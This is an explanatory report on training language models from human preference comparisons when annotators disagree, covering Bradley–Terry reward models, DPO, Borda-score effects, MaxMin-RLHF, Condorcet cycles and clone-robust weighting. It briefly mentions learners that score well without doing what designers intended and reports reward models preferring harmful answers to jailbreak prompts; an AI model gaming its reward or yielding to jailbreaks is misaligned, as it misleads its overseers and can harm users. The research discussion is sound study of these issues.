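# Training language models on human preferences when annotators disagree: modelling the differences and exploring new responses

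## How language models are trained on human preferences

In preference-based training, people choose which of several responses they prefer, and the training makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the ones they chose. It comes after pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The annotators who compare the responses are often paid contractors and sometimes other language models used in place of people.

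Ordinary reinforcement learning requires someone to write a reward function, a rule that scores what the learner does. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain that this is hard in complex domains, where learners find ways to score well without doing what the designer wanted. They trace the alternative, inferring the objective from comparisons between behaviours, to two independent papers from 2011.

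*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Those models are now obsolete, but the three-stage training method is still standard. The paper includes the request "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", an invented example based on what OpenAI's customers typed. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check career advice. Response A might list practical steps, such as taking a course or asking for a new project. Response B might suggest time off and some questions about whether the career still fits.

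### Demonstrations, then comparisons

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The resulting model follows instructions tolerably well. Later training starts from this model and uses a fixed copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how much the model has changed.

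We will treat a language model as a policy $\pi$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Written answers cost a lot, and the career prompt has no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. In the second stage, therefore, the model writes several responses to each prompt and the annotator ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so an annotator who ranks nine responses supplies 36 comparisons.

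### Fitting a reward to the comparisons

The comparisons have to become something a training algorithm can maximise. The usual method supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that annotators tend to pick the response with the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes "tend to" exact:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

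If A and B have equal scores, the annotator picks each half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the annotator picks A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to the career prompt would not change them. A score therefore means nothing by itself and cannot be compared with a score on a different prompt. The model also rules out cycles, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real human preferences contain them.

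The reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Engineers commonly build it from the fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, which predicts tokens, and putting in its place a layer that outputs one number. Its parameters $\phi$ then minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

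where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator passed over. Suppose the network puts A two points above B. If the annotator chose A, the loss is about 0.13. If the annotator chose B, it is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. With many comparisons of the same pair the pushes balance when the predicted probability matches the observed share. If A wins 70 per cent of the time, the gap settles at $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. In practice most pairs get very few labels, and the network has to carry over what it learned from similar prompts and responses.

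### Optimising the policy against the reward

In the third stage the language model itself changes. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses the policy gives. The divergence is zero when the policy and reference model agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it counts against the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned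 from, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Ouyang and colleagues pursued this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy in small steps. The objective also has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Put both terms inside one average, so that the quantity to maximise is $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, this equals the average of

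$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that and leaves behind a term $-\log Z(x)$ that the policy cannot affect. What remains is the divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised denominator. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

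$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For example, if A and B are the only possible answers to the career prompt, the reference model gives A 80 per cent of the time, and B's reward is higher by 1, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives B about 40 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives B about 65 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ nearly always. The annotators' preference is the same in all three cases, with B chosen in about 73 comparisons out of 100.

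### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for $\pi^*$ is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the sum, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons with no separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

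The Bradley–Terry probability needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which now plays the part of the reward. The DPO loss is then the reward model's loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$:

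$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The method doesn't require fitting a second network or generating text during training.

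DPO and the three-stage recipe have the same ideal solution, but they may produce different models. Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum rather than throughout training, which makes it easier to overfit. DPO has no separate reward model, but Liu and colleagues point out that it still relies on a single hidden score for each response and on the Bradley–Terry model to link scores to choices.

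### Offline and online training

Training methods also differ in when the responses that annotators compare are written, and by which model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), compares the options. In offline training, the initial model writes all the responses and annotators compare them before optimisation begins. In online training, the current policy writes a small batch of responses, annotators compare them, and the reward model and policy are both updated slightly before the improved policy writes the next batch. Periodic training falls between the two. It has a few large rounds, each of which fits a new reward model to all the comparisons so far and trains a new policy from the initial one. Ouyang and colleagues said their method could be repeated in this way, though most of their comparisons were of responses from the supervised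 models.

The word "online" is used in two senses. Raheja and Pochhi class PPO as an online method because it generates new responses throughout training. But the reward model scores those responses, and annotators need not see any of them. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call the same procedure offline if all the comparisons were collected before optimisation. Their sense is more useful for discussing which responses annotators have had a chance to judge. It also allows for intermediate cases, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses "only partially online" for methods that collect comparisons in batches after each model update.

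### Passive and active exploration

Exploration means generating and labelling responses whose value is still uncertain, in order to learn more. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more comparisons would reduce it. However, if a thousand annotators have already compared responses A and B and split evenly, the outcome of the next comparison is unpredictable, but collecting it would add little to what is known about the average preference.

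*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "passive exploration" for the standard practice of sampling both responses from the language model. If the current policy answers the career prompt with practical steps 95 times in 100, most pairs will be two lists of practical steps. The annotator's choice then shows which list the annotator prefers but gives no information about response B. Unusual responses appear only occasionally, by chance.

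Active exploration chooses responses based on what the reward model could learn from comparing them. An algorithm might generate a hundred candidates, estimate the reward model's uncertainty about each, and send the annotator a pair that includes one with high uncertainty. Active exploration can also change the policy's training objective by adding a bonus for responses about which little is known. Dwaracherla and colleagues use a slightly broader definition that includes any scheme that uses past feedback to select responses, even one that simply favours high predicted reward. The narrower sense, deliberately seeking uncertain responses, is the one that matters for finding responses a model rarely produces.

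### Two assumptions

All of this machinery works as intended only if the sampled responses cover what matters and if all annotators share one reward.

Raheja and Pochhi define coverage by comparing a policy $\pi$ with $\mu(y \mid x)$, the probability that data collection produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. Global coverage requires that, for every policy $\pi$, the average of $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ over that policy's responses is at most some constant. Partial coverage requires this only for the optimal policy. The ratio is large where a policy would often give a response that data collection almost never produced. Suppose the best answer to the career prompt is a third kind, C, which the reference model gives once in a million attempts. Even 200,000 comparisons of two responses each would have only about a one in three chance of including it.

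Online training helps, but researchers disagree about how much. Xie and colleagues prove that, when the reference model rarely gives the best response, online DPO with passive exploration can need a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$ to find it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* offers a more hopeful theorem, in which each update improves the policy's coverage and so makes the next update more accurate, without deliberate exploration. The theorem requires a sufficiently large batch, an important condition because a model learns little about a kind of response that never appears in the batch. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) takes the more cautious view that online preference training mostly reshapes the range of responses a model already has.

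The reward function $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the response but not on the person judging, so it implicitly assumes that all annotators share the same reward. Liu and colleagues point out that the comparison therefore follows the same probability model whoever provides the label. They add that real annotators differ in "expertise, attention, values, and consistency". That list mixes several things, so this report separates three reasons why two annotators might judge the same pair differently.

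One source of disagreement is random error. An annotator may be tired, click the wrong button, or find the two responses so close that the choice is nearly random. The same person might well choose differently if asked again the next day. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such errors, which average out as comparisons accumulate.

Annotators may also disagree because they lack information. Ouyang and colleagues warn that their annotators did not write the prompts and so could misunderstand what users meant. One annotator might picture a burnt-out nurse and pick the response about time off, while another pictures a bored accountant and picks the practical steps. They might agree if they knew who had asked. Adding a sentence of context to the prompt could therefore resolve the disagreement, while collecting more labels from equally uninformed people would not.

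The last source of disagreement is a difference in values. Two annotators may know the same facts about the nurse and still disagree, because one thinks good advice helps people do their job and the other thinks it helps them ask whether they want the job. Repeating the question or adding context will not resolve this disagreement. The term "heterogeneous preferences" refers to stable differences of this sort.

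A preference label does not record why the annotator chose one response over the other. Suppose 100 annotators each compare responses A and B, and 60 choose A. Every annotator may have a slight preference for A but sometimes choose B, or 60 may always choose A and the other 40 always choose B. The reward model learns the same gap between the rewards for A and B, about 0.41, in both cases.

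## What a single reward model learns when annotators disagree

A reward model cannot tell annotators who all waver from annotators who have split into two camps, because its loss depends on them only through their average. To see this, fix the prompt and leave it out of the notation. Suppose the annotators fall into groups, group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the labels, and its members choose response $a$ over response $b$ with probability $p_u(a \succ b)$. A label picked at random then favours $a$ with probability

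$$\bar p(a \succ b) = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u(a \succ b).$$

If the reward model predicts probability $q$ for that choice, its average loss on the pair is $-\bar p \log q - (1-\bar p)\log(1-q)$. The derivative with respect to $q$ is $(q-\bar p)/\big(q(1-q)\big)$, which is zero only when $q = \bar p$. Minimising this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the same argument to the whole reward-learning loss and conclude that the fit implicitly averages the groups' choice probabilities.

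Each group's weight is its share of the labels, so a group that answers twice as many questions counts twice as much. The average does not account for how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the poorer minority, the information may determine whether they can afford college. Training on the pooled choices makes the assistant mention the grant less often.

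### Two responses, then three

In the following example, what a single reward model learns depends heavily on which responses annotators see. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be three responses to one prompt. Given two responses, each annotator always picks the one they value more.

| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of annotators | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
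| Mean value | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

If annotators compare only $x$ and $y$, then $x$ wins 60 per cent of the time and its reward is higher than $y$'s by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. But $y$ has a much higher mean value, because the majority would lose very little by getting $y$, while the minority would lose a great deal by getting $x$.

Now suppose annotators compare all three pairs equally often. Response $x$ beats $z$ 60 per cent of the time, and $y$ always beats $z$. The best-fitting rewards, shifted to sum to zero, are about 0.31 for $x$, 0.62 for $y$ and −0.93 for $z$. The reward for $y$ is now about 0.31 higher than the reward for $x$, although no annotator has changed their preference between the two.

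These rewards predict that $x$ beats $y$ 42 per cent of the time, when the true average is 60, and they miss the other two pairs by the same 18 points. A reward model can always match the average for a single pair exactly, but with three pairs it has only two independent reward gaps to adjust, so it generally can't match all three averages of a mixed population.

### Ranking by Borda score

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the fit does when it can't match every average. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. At the minimum of the loss, every response $a$ then satisfies

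$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} \bar p(a \succ c).$$

The left side is the number of wins that the rewards predict for $a$ if it meets each other response once. The right side is the number of wins it really gets, on average. Raising $r(a)$ raises every term on the left, so a response with a higher reward has more predicted wins and therefore more real ones. The ranking by reward is the same as the ranking by Borda score, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. In the example the Borda scores are 0.6 for $x$, 0.7 for $y$ and 0.2 for $z$. (In practice engineers often add a small penalty on large scores, which changes the rewards but not their order.)

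The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate no points from a voter who ranks it last, one point from a voter who ranks it second to last, and so on. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda score is an average of percentiles. Each annotator ranks the responses, and a response's score is its average position in those rankings. How strongly an annotator prefers one response to another therefore affects the score only through the other responses ranked between them. The minority rank $z$ between $y$ and $x$, which makes their preference for $y$ look strong, while the majority rank nothing in the sample between $x$ and $y$. A fourth response that the majority valued at 0.95 would have fallen between the two and moved the result back towards $x$.

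Comparing more responses does not guarantee that the reward model ranks them by mean value. Here $y$ has the highest mean and finishes first, but if the majority valued $y$ at 0.1 instead of 0.9, every annotator would make the same choices. The reward model would still put $y$ first, even though $x$ would have the higher mean (0.60 against 0.46). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by mean value.

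When a single annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, inconsistent answers reveal how close two responses are in reward. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that with just two annotators, pooled answers about two responses don't determine the mean reward gap. If the pooled share for one response is 60 per cent, both annotators may have a reward gap of 0.405, or one may choose it 99.99 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, which gives a mean gap of about 3.9. The error can be arbitrarily large, though they note that other work recovers more when there are enough different responses to compare.

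Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking by reward does match the ranking by mean value when annotators' departures from the mean are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Random error often meets these conditions. Stable differences in values usually don't, because some responses divide people more than others. In the example, annotators disagree sharply about $x$ and hardly at all about $y$.

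Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority pretended to prefer $z$ to $y$, the scores would be 0.6 for $x$, 0.5 for $z$ and 0.4 for $y$, so the majority's favourite, $x$, would win.

### How sampling changes the ranking

The theorem assumes equally frequent pairs, but a language model does not give all its responses equally often. Suppose a policy gives $x$, $y$ and $z$ with probabilities $q_x$, $q_y$ and $q_z$, and annotators compare independent samples from it. Each response's wins now count in proportion to how often its opponent appears. The weighted win rate of $y$ exceeds that of $x$ by

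$$0.4\,q_z - 0.1\,(q_x + q_y),$$

which is positive only if $q_z$ is above 0.2. The pooled rewards put $y$ first if the policy gives $z$ more than a fifth of the time and $x$ first if it gives $z$ less often, however it divides the rest between $x$ and $y$.

Training can push a policy across that threshold. If the reference model gives the three responses equally often, the first fit favours $y$. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy for those rewards gives $z$ about 11 per cent of the time. If the next batch of comparisons comes from this policy and the reward model learns from that batch alone, the second fit favours $x$, even though the annotators and their values haven't changed. So when annotators differ, exploration can do more than reduce uncertainty about the ranking, because the choice of which responses to generate helps determine it.

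Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the Borda result on artificial data. They numbered the alternatives from 0 to 1 and gave each a value equal to its number, except that those from 0.8 upwards were worth either twice their number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The mean value still rises steadily with the number, but the alternative at 0.9 wins only half its comparisons, while the one at 0.7 wins 80 per cent. The learned rewards closely followed the win rates rather than the means.

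They also tested pooling on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 3.7 per cent of cases. One trained only on the helpfulness labels did so in 52.4 per cent, and one trained on both in 25.1 per cent. The disagreement here came from two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, but the problem for the reward model is the same, because the data do not record which standard an annotator was applying.

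### How far the average lies from each group

Chakraborty and colleagues tried to put a number on what a group loses when its labels go into a common pool. They assume that the reward is linear, $r_\phi(a) = \langle \phi, \psi(a) \rangle$, where $\psi(a)$ is a list of numerical features of the response, of length (norm) at most $D$, and $\phi$ is the list of weights that the reward model learns. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that reproduce the pooled choices and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that reproduce the choices of group $u$. Their Lemma 1 is

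$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is again the group's share of the labels, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. The definition of $\epsilon$ uses the total variation distance between two groups' choices, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between their probabilities of choosing the same one. $\epsilon$ is the distance from group $u$ to a comparison group $j$, minus the largest distance from any other group to $j$. The lemma applies to a group with positive $\epsilon$. In the proof, $j$ is one of the two groups that are furthest apart, and the minority is the group furthest from $j$, so a "minority" has unusual preferences but is not necessarily small.

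If there are two groups and one supplies 10 per cent of the labels, the average lies nine-tenths of the way from that group's choices to the other group's, which accounts for the factor $1-\eta(u)$. Choice probabilities can change by at most $4D$ for each unit of change in $\phi$, so a large difference in choices requires a large difference in weights. The lemma also assumes that some $\phi^*$ reproduces the pooled choices, but none does in the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$.

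Theorem 1 extends the lemma from the reward model to the policy. Write $F_u(\pi)$ for the training objective as group $u$ would want it, meaning the average of the group's own reward under policy $\pi$ minus the KL penalty. The alignment gap is $F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})$, where $\pi_u^*$ is the best policy for group $u$ and $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the best policy for the pooled reward. The theorem is

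$$\text{Align-Gap} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{D^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\Psi^\top\Psi$ built from the response features, $L_\pi$ is $1/c$ if no response has probability below $c$, and $\beta$ is again the weight on the KL penalty.

The proof does not support this exact bound. It bounds the gap from below by a constant times $\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\|^2$, then substitutes the bound from Lemma 1 without squaring $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. Both factors are at most 1, so squaring them would weaken the bound. An earlier step should also have $L_\pi^2$ instead of $L_\pi$.

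There is a more direct way to see what the theorem measures. Since $\pi_u^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_u/\beta}$, substituting it into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_u^*).$$

This gap is zero only if $\pi$ is the group's best policy. If two groups have different best policies, any single policy leaves a gap for at least one of them.

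Suppose one group gives response A a reward 1 higher than B, the other group does the opposite, the reference model gives each response half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The first group's best policy gives A 73 per cent of the time and the second group's gives it 27 per cent. An even split between A and B, which looks like the fairest compromise, leaves both groups with a gap of 0.12. Knowing every group's reward perfectly would not remove the gap, and neither would the MaxMin objective that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, which serves the worst-off group. They call Theorem 1 an impossibility result for training with a single reward, but the impossibility comes from giving everyone the same policy. A policy that answered each group differently could avoid it.

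One of their experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80 per cent preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. The policy trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A review can easily be both short and positive, so much of the minority's loss came from pooling and was avoidable.

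In another experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and had GPT-4 simulate two groups of annotators. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. The researchers varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data and measured how often a single reward model agreed with each.

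| Majority : minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.568 |

At 10:1 the reward model agrees with the minority less than half the time. Most of the drop has already happened at 2:1, as expected when two groups want opposite things and the larger one decides which response gets the higher reward. The total is the unweighted average of the two groups' accuracies. If the test had used the same 10:1 mix as the training data, overall accuracy would have been about 0.69, practically the same as with equal groups, and nobody would have noticed the problem from that figure. The instructions were deliberately opposed and the annotators simulated, so the table shows what can happen rather than how often it does. Reward models have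 improved since, but the averaging identity holds for a model of any size.

### Condorcet cycles

Majority choices can also contradict one another, even when each annotator's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. To match these choices, A's reward would have to exceed B's by $\log 2$, B's would have to exceed C's by $\log 2$, and C's would have to exceed A's by $\log 2$. No three numbers can satisfy all three conditions, and the best fit gives every response the same reward.

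When majority preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on the voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, in which A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. C wins under Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. B wins under ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle by discarding its narrowest majority. If every pair is compared equally often, a reward model fitted to the comparisons would give C the highest reward, matching Borda count even though nobody chose that rule.

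Another voting rule would not remove the dependence on other responses. Conitzer and colleagues explain this with a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. It shows that, with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship can turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order two alternatives using only people's preferences between those two. Voting rules usually avoid dictatorship by letting other alternatives affect the order of a pair, as $z$ affects the order of $x$ and $y$. Rules differ in how they do this, and some are much more sensitive to other alternatives than others.

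### Richer representations

One might hope that a more capable reward model would overcome these conflicts. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, explain why it might not. A reward model first turns a response $a$ into a list of numbers, its representation $h(a)$, and then computes a score from that list. Two responses with the same representation must get the same score. Let $\tilde p_h(a \succ b)$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that the representation cannot distinguish from $(a,b)$. The excess loss, meaning the loss above what perfect knowledge of $\bar p$ would give, is then exactly

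$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_h)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p_h \,\|\, \sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big)\big].$$

The left-hand term is the embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same. The right-hand term is the agreement cost, which comes from fitting a single set of scores to the preferences between responses that the representation still distinguishes. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a three-way cycle like the one above. If the representation merges two of the responses, the conflicting majorities cancel and the cycle disappears, but the reward model can no longer tell those two responses apart. If it separates all three, the embedding loss is zero but the cycle remains.

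They prove a lower bound on the excess loss that combines the error from merging responses with the frequency of cycles. Cycles in which some majority is lopsided get less weight. The bound also covers DPO, because DPO's implied reward is one number per response. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they enlarged the representation.

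They also report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate size, and argue from this that the richest representation may not be the best. But if a larger representation keeps all the information in a smaller one, the reward model can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. A minimum at an intermediate size must have another cause, such as limited data, incomplete fitting or the limits that Dong and colleagues' theorem places on reward gaps. In the three-way cycle, the best total is the same whether the representation merges two responses or separates all three. The decomposition does establish that better representations remove only the embedding loss. The conflict between annotators remains, and a single reward can't express it however large the model is.

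It is less clear how common cycles are in real preference data. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem that, under general preferences, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows. But a single cycle among thousands of responses may matter little. Pooled choices can also be impossible to fit even when they contain no cycle. In the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, majorities prefer $x$ to $y$, $x$ to $z$ and $y$ to $z$, which is consistent, yet no rewards reproduce the percentages.

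### Near-duplicate responses

Because a Borda score averages over opponents, it changes when some opponents appear several times. In the three-response example, $y$ ranks first. If we add three rewordings of $y$ that every annotator finds exactly as good as the original, three of the five opponents of each version of $y$ are other versions, against which it wins only half the comparisons. Its Borda score therefore falls from 0.70 to 0.58. Response $x$ still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, so it moves into first place.

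Voting theorists call near-copies of an option clones. Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to reward models by requiring that adding a response very similar to an existing one change the learned rewards only slightly. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model, which penalizes large scores, does not meet this requirement.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight the responses. They treat every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. Each response in the dataset gets a weight equal to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other in the dataset. They then multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of its two responses. Adding a near-copy of a response mostly splits the original's weight between the two. In their illustration, three points in a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding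 a fourth point close to the third leaves the first two at 0.34 and 0.24, while the third and its neighbour share the remaining 0.42. They prove that the weighted fit passes their test, provided that each annotator values similar responses similarly.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original dataset, the standard fit gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. After they added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest. The weighted fit hardly changed. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and they make no claim about how often duplicates cause problems in practice. Their theorems also assume many comparisons of every pair, whereas a freshly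 generated response usually appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first.

The weighting also requires someone to decide which responses count as similar and how far the space of possible responses extends. Procaccia and colleagues describe the weighted fit as an approximation to comparing every response in that space, so a large region of unwanted responses could influence the ranking of the good ones. The method protects only against copies, and in the example $z$ differs from both $x$ and $y$, so adding it can still change which of them comes first.

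## Collecting comparisons that can show differences between people

Fitting one reward to pooled labels hides who preferred what, but information about people's differences can also be lost when the comparisons are collected. The people collecting them decide who the annotators are, what they should represent, how many judge each prompt, whether to record who gave which answer, and where the candidate responses come from. Any of these choices can hide differences that no later method can recover.

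### What annotators represent

An annotator choosing between practical steps and time off for the career prompt could pick the response the developer would want, the one most users would find helpful, or the one she likes best herself. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that developers rarely make clear which they want, and distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, annotators apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. Under *evidence*, they help the developer learn a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's views, such as whether people there would find a joke offensive. Under *authority*, they settle a question because they represent the public, as a small legislature might, and the developer has reason to follow their decision even when the developer disagrees.

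The annotators' role determines what to do when they disagree. If they extend the developer's judgement, a split means that someone misread what the developer wants, and a majority vote or a ruling from the developer can resolve it. A majority vote also makes sense for facts, because if annotators err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. But if the aim is to learn a community's views, the split is part of the finding, and replacing a 60–40 split with the single label "offensive" discards it. If the annotators have the authority to decide, their disagreement is legitimate, and how to turn it into a decision is a question of fairness. Coyne suggests majority rule as a starting point but notes that some philosophers reject it.

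Annotators' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Developers often compare annotators' answers with their own or with one another's. That works for extension, and agreement between annotators is also a reasonable check on facts. But if annotators are supposed to represent a population, removing those who disagree makes them less representative. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they used 75 per cent agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when hiring. Coyne classes this as extension. Anthropic's researchers let the HH-RLHF annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne classes as evidence.

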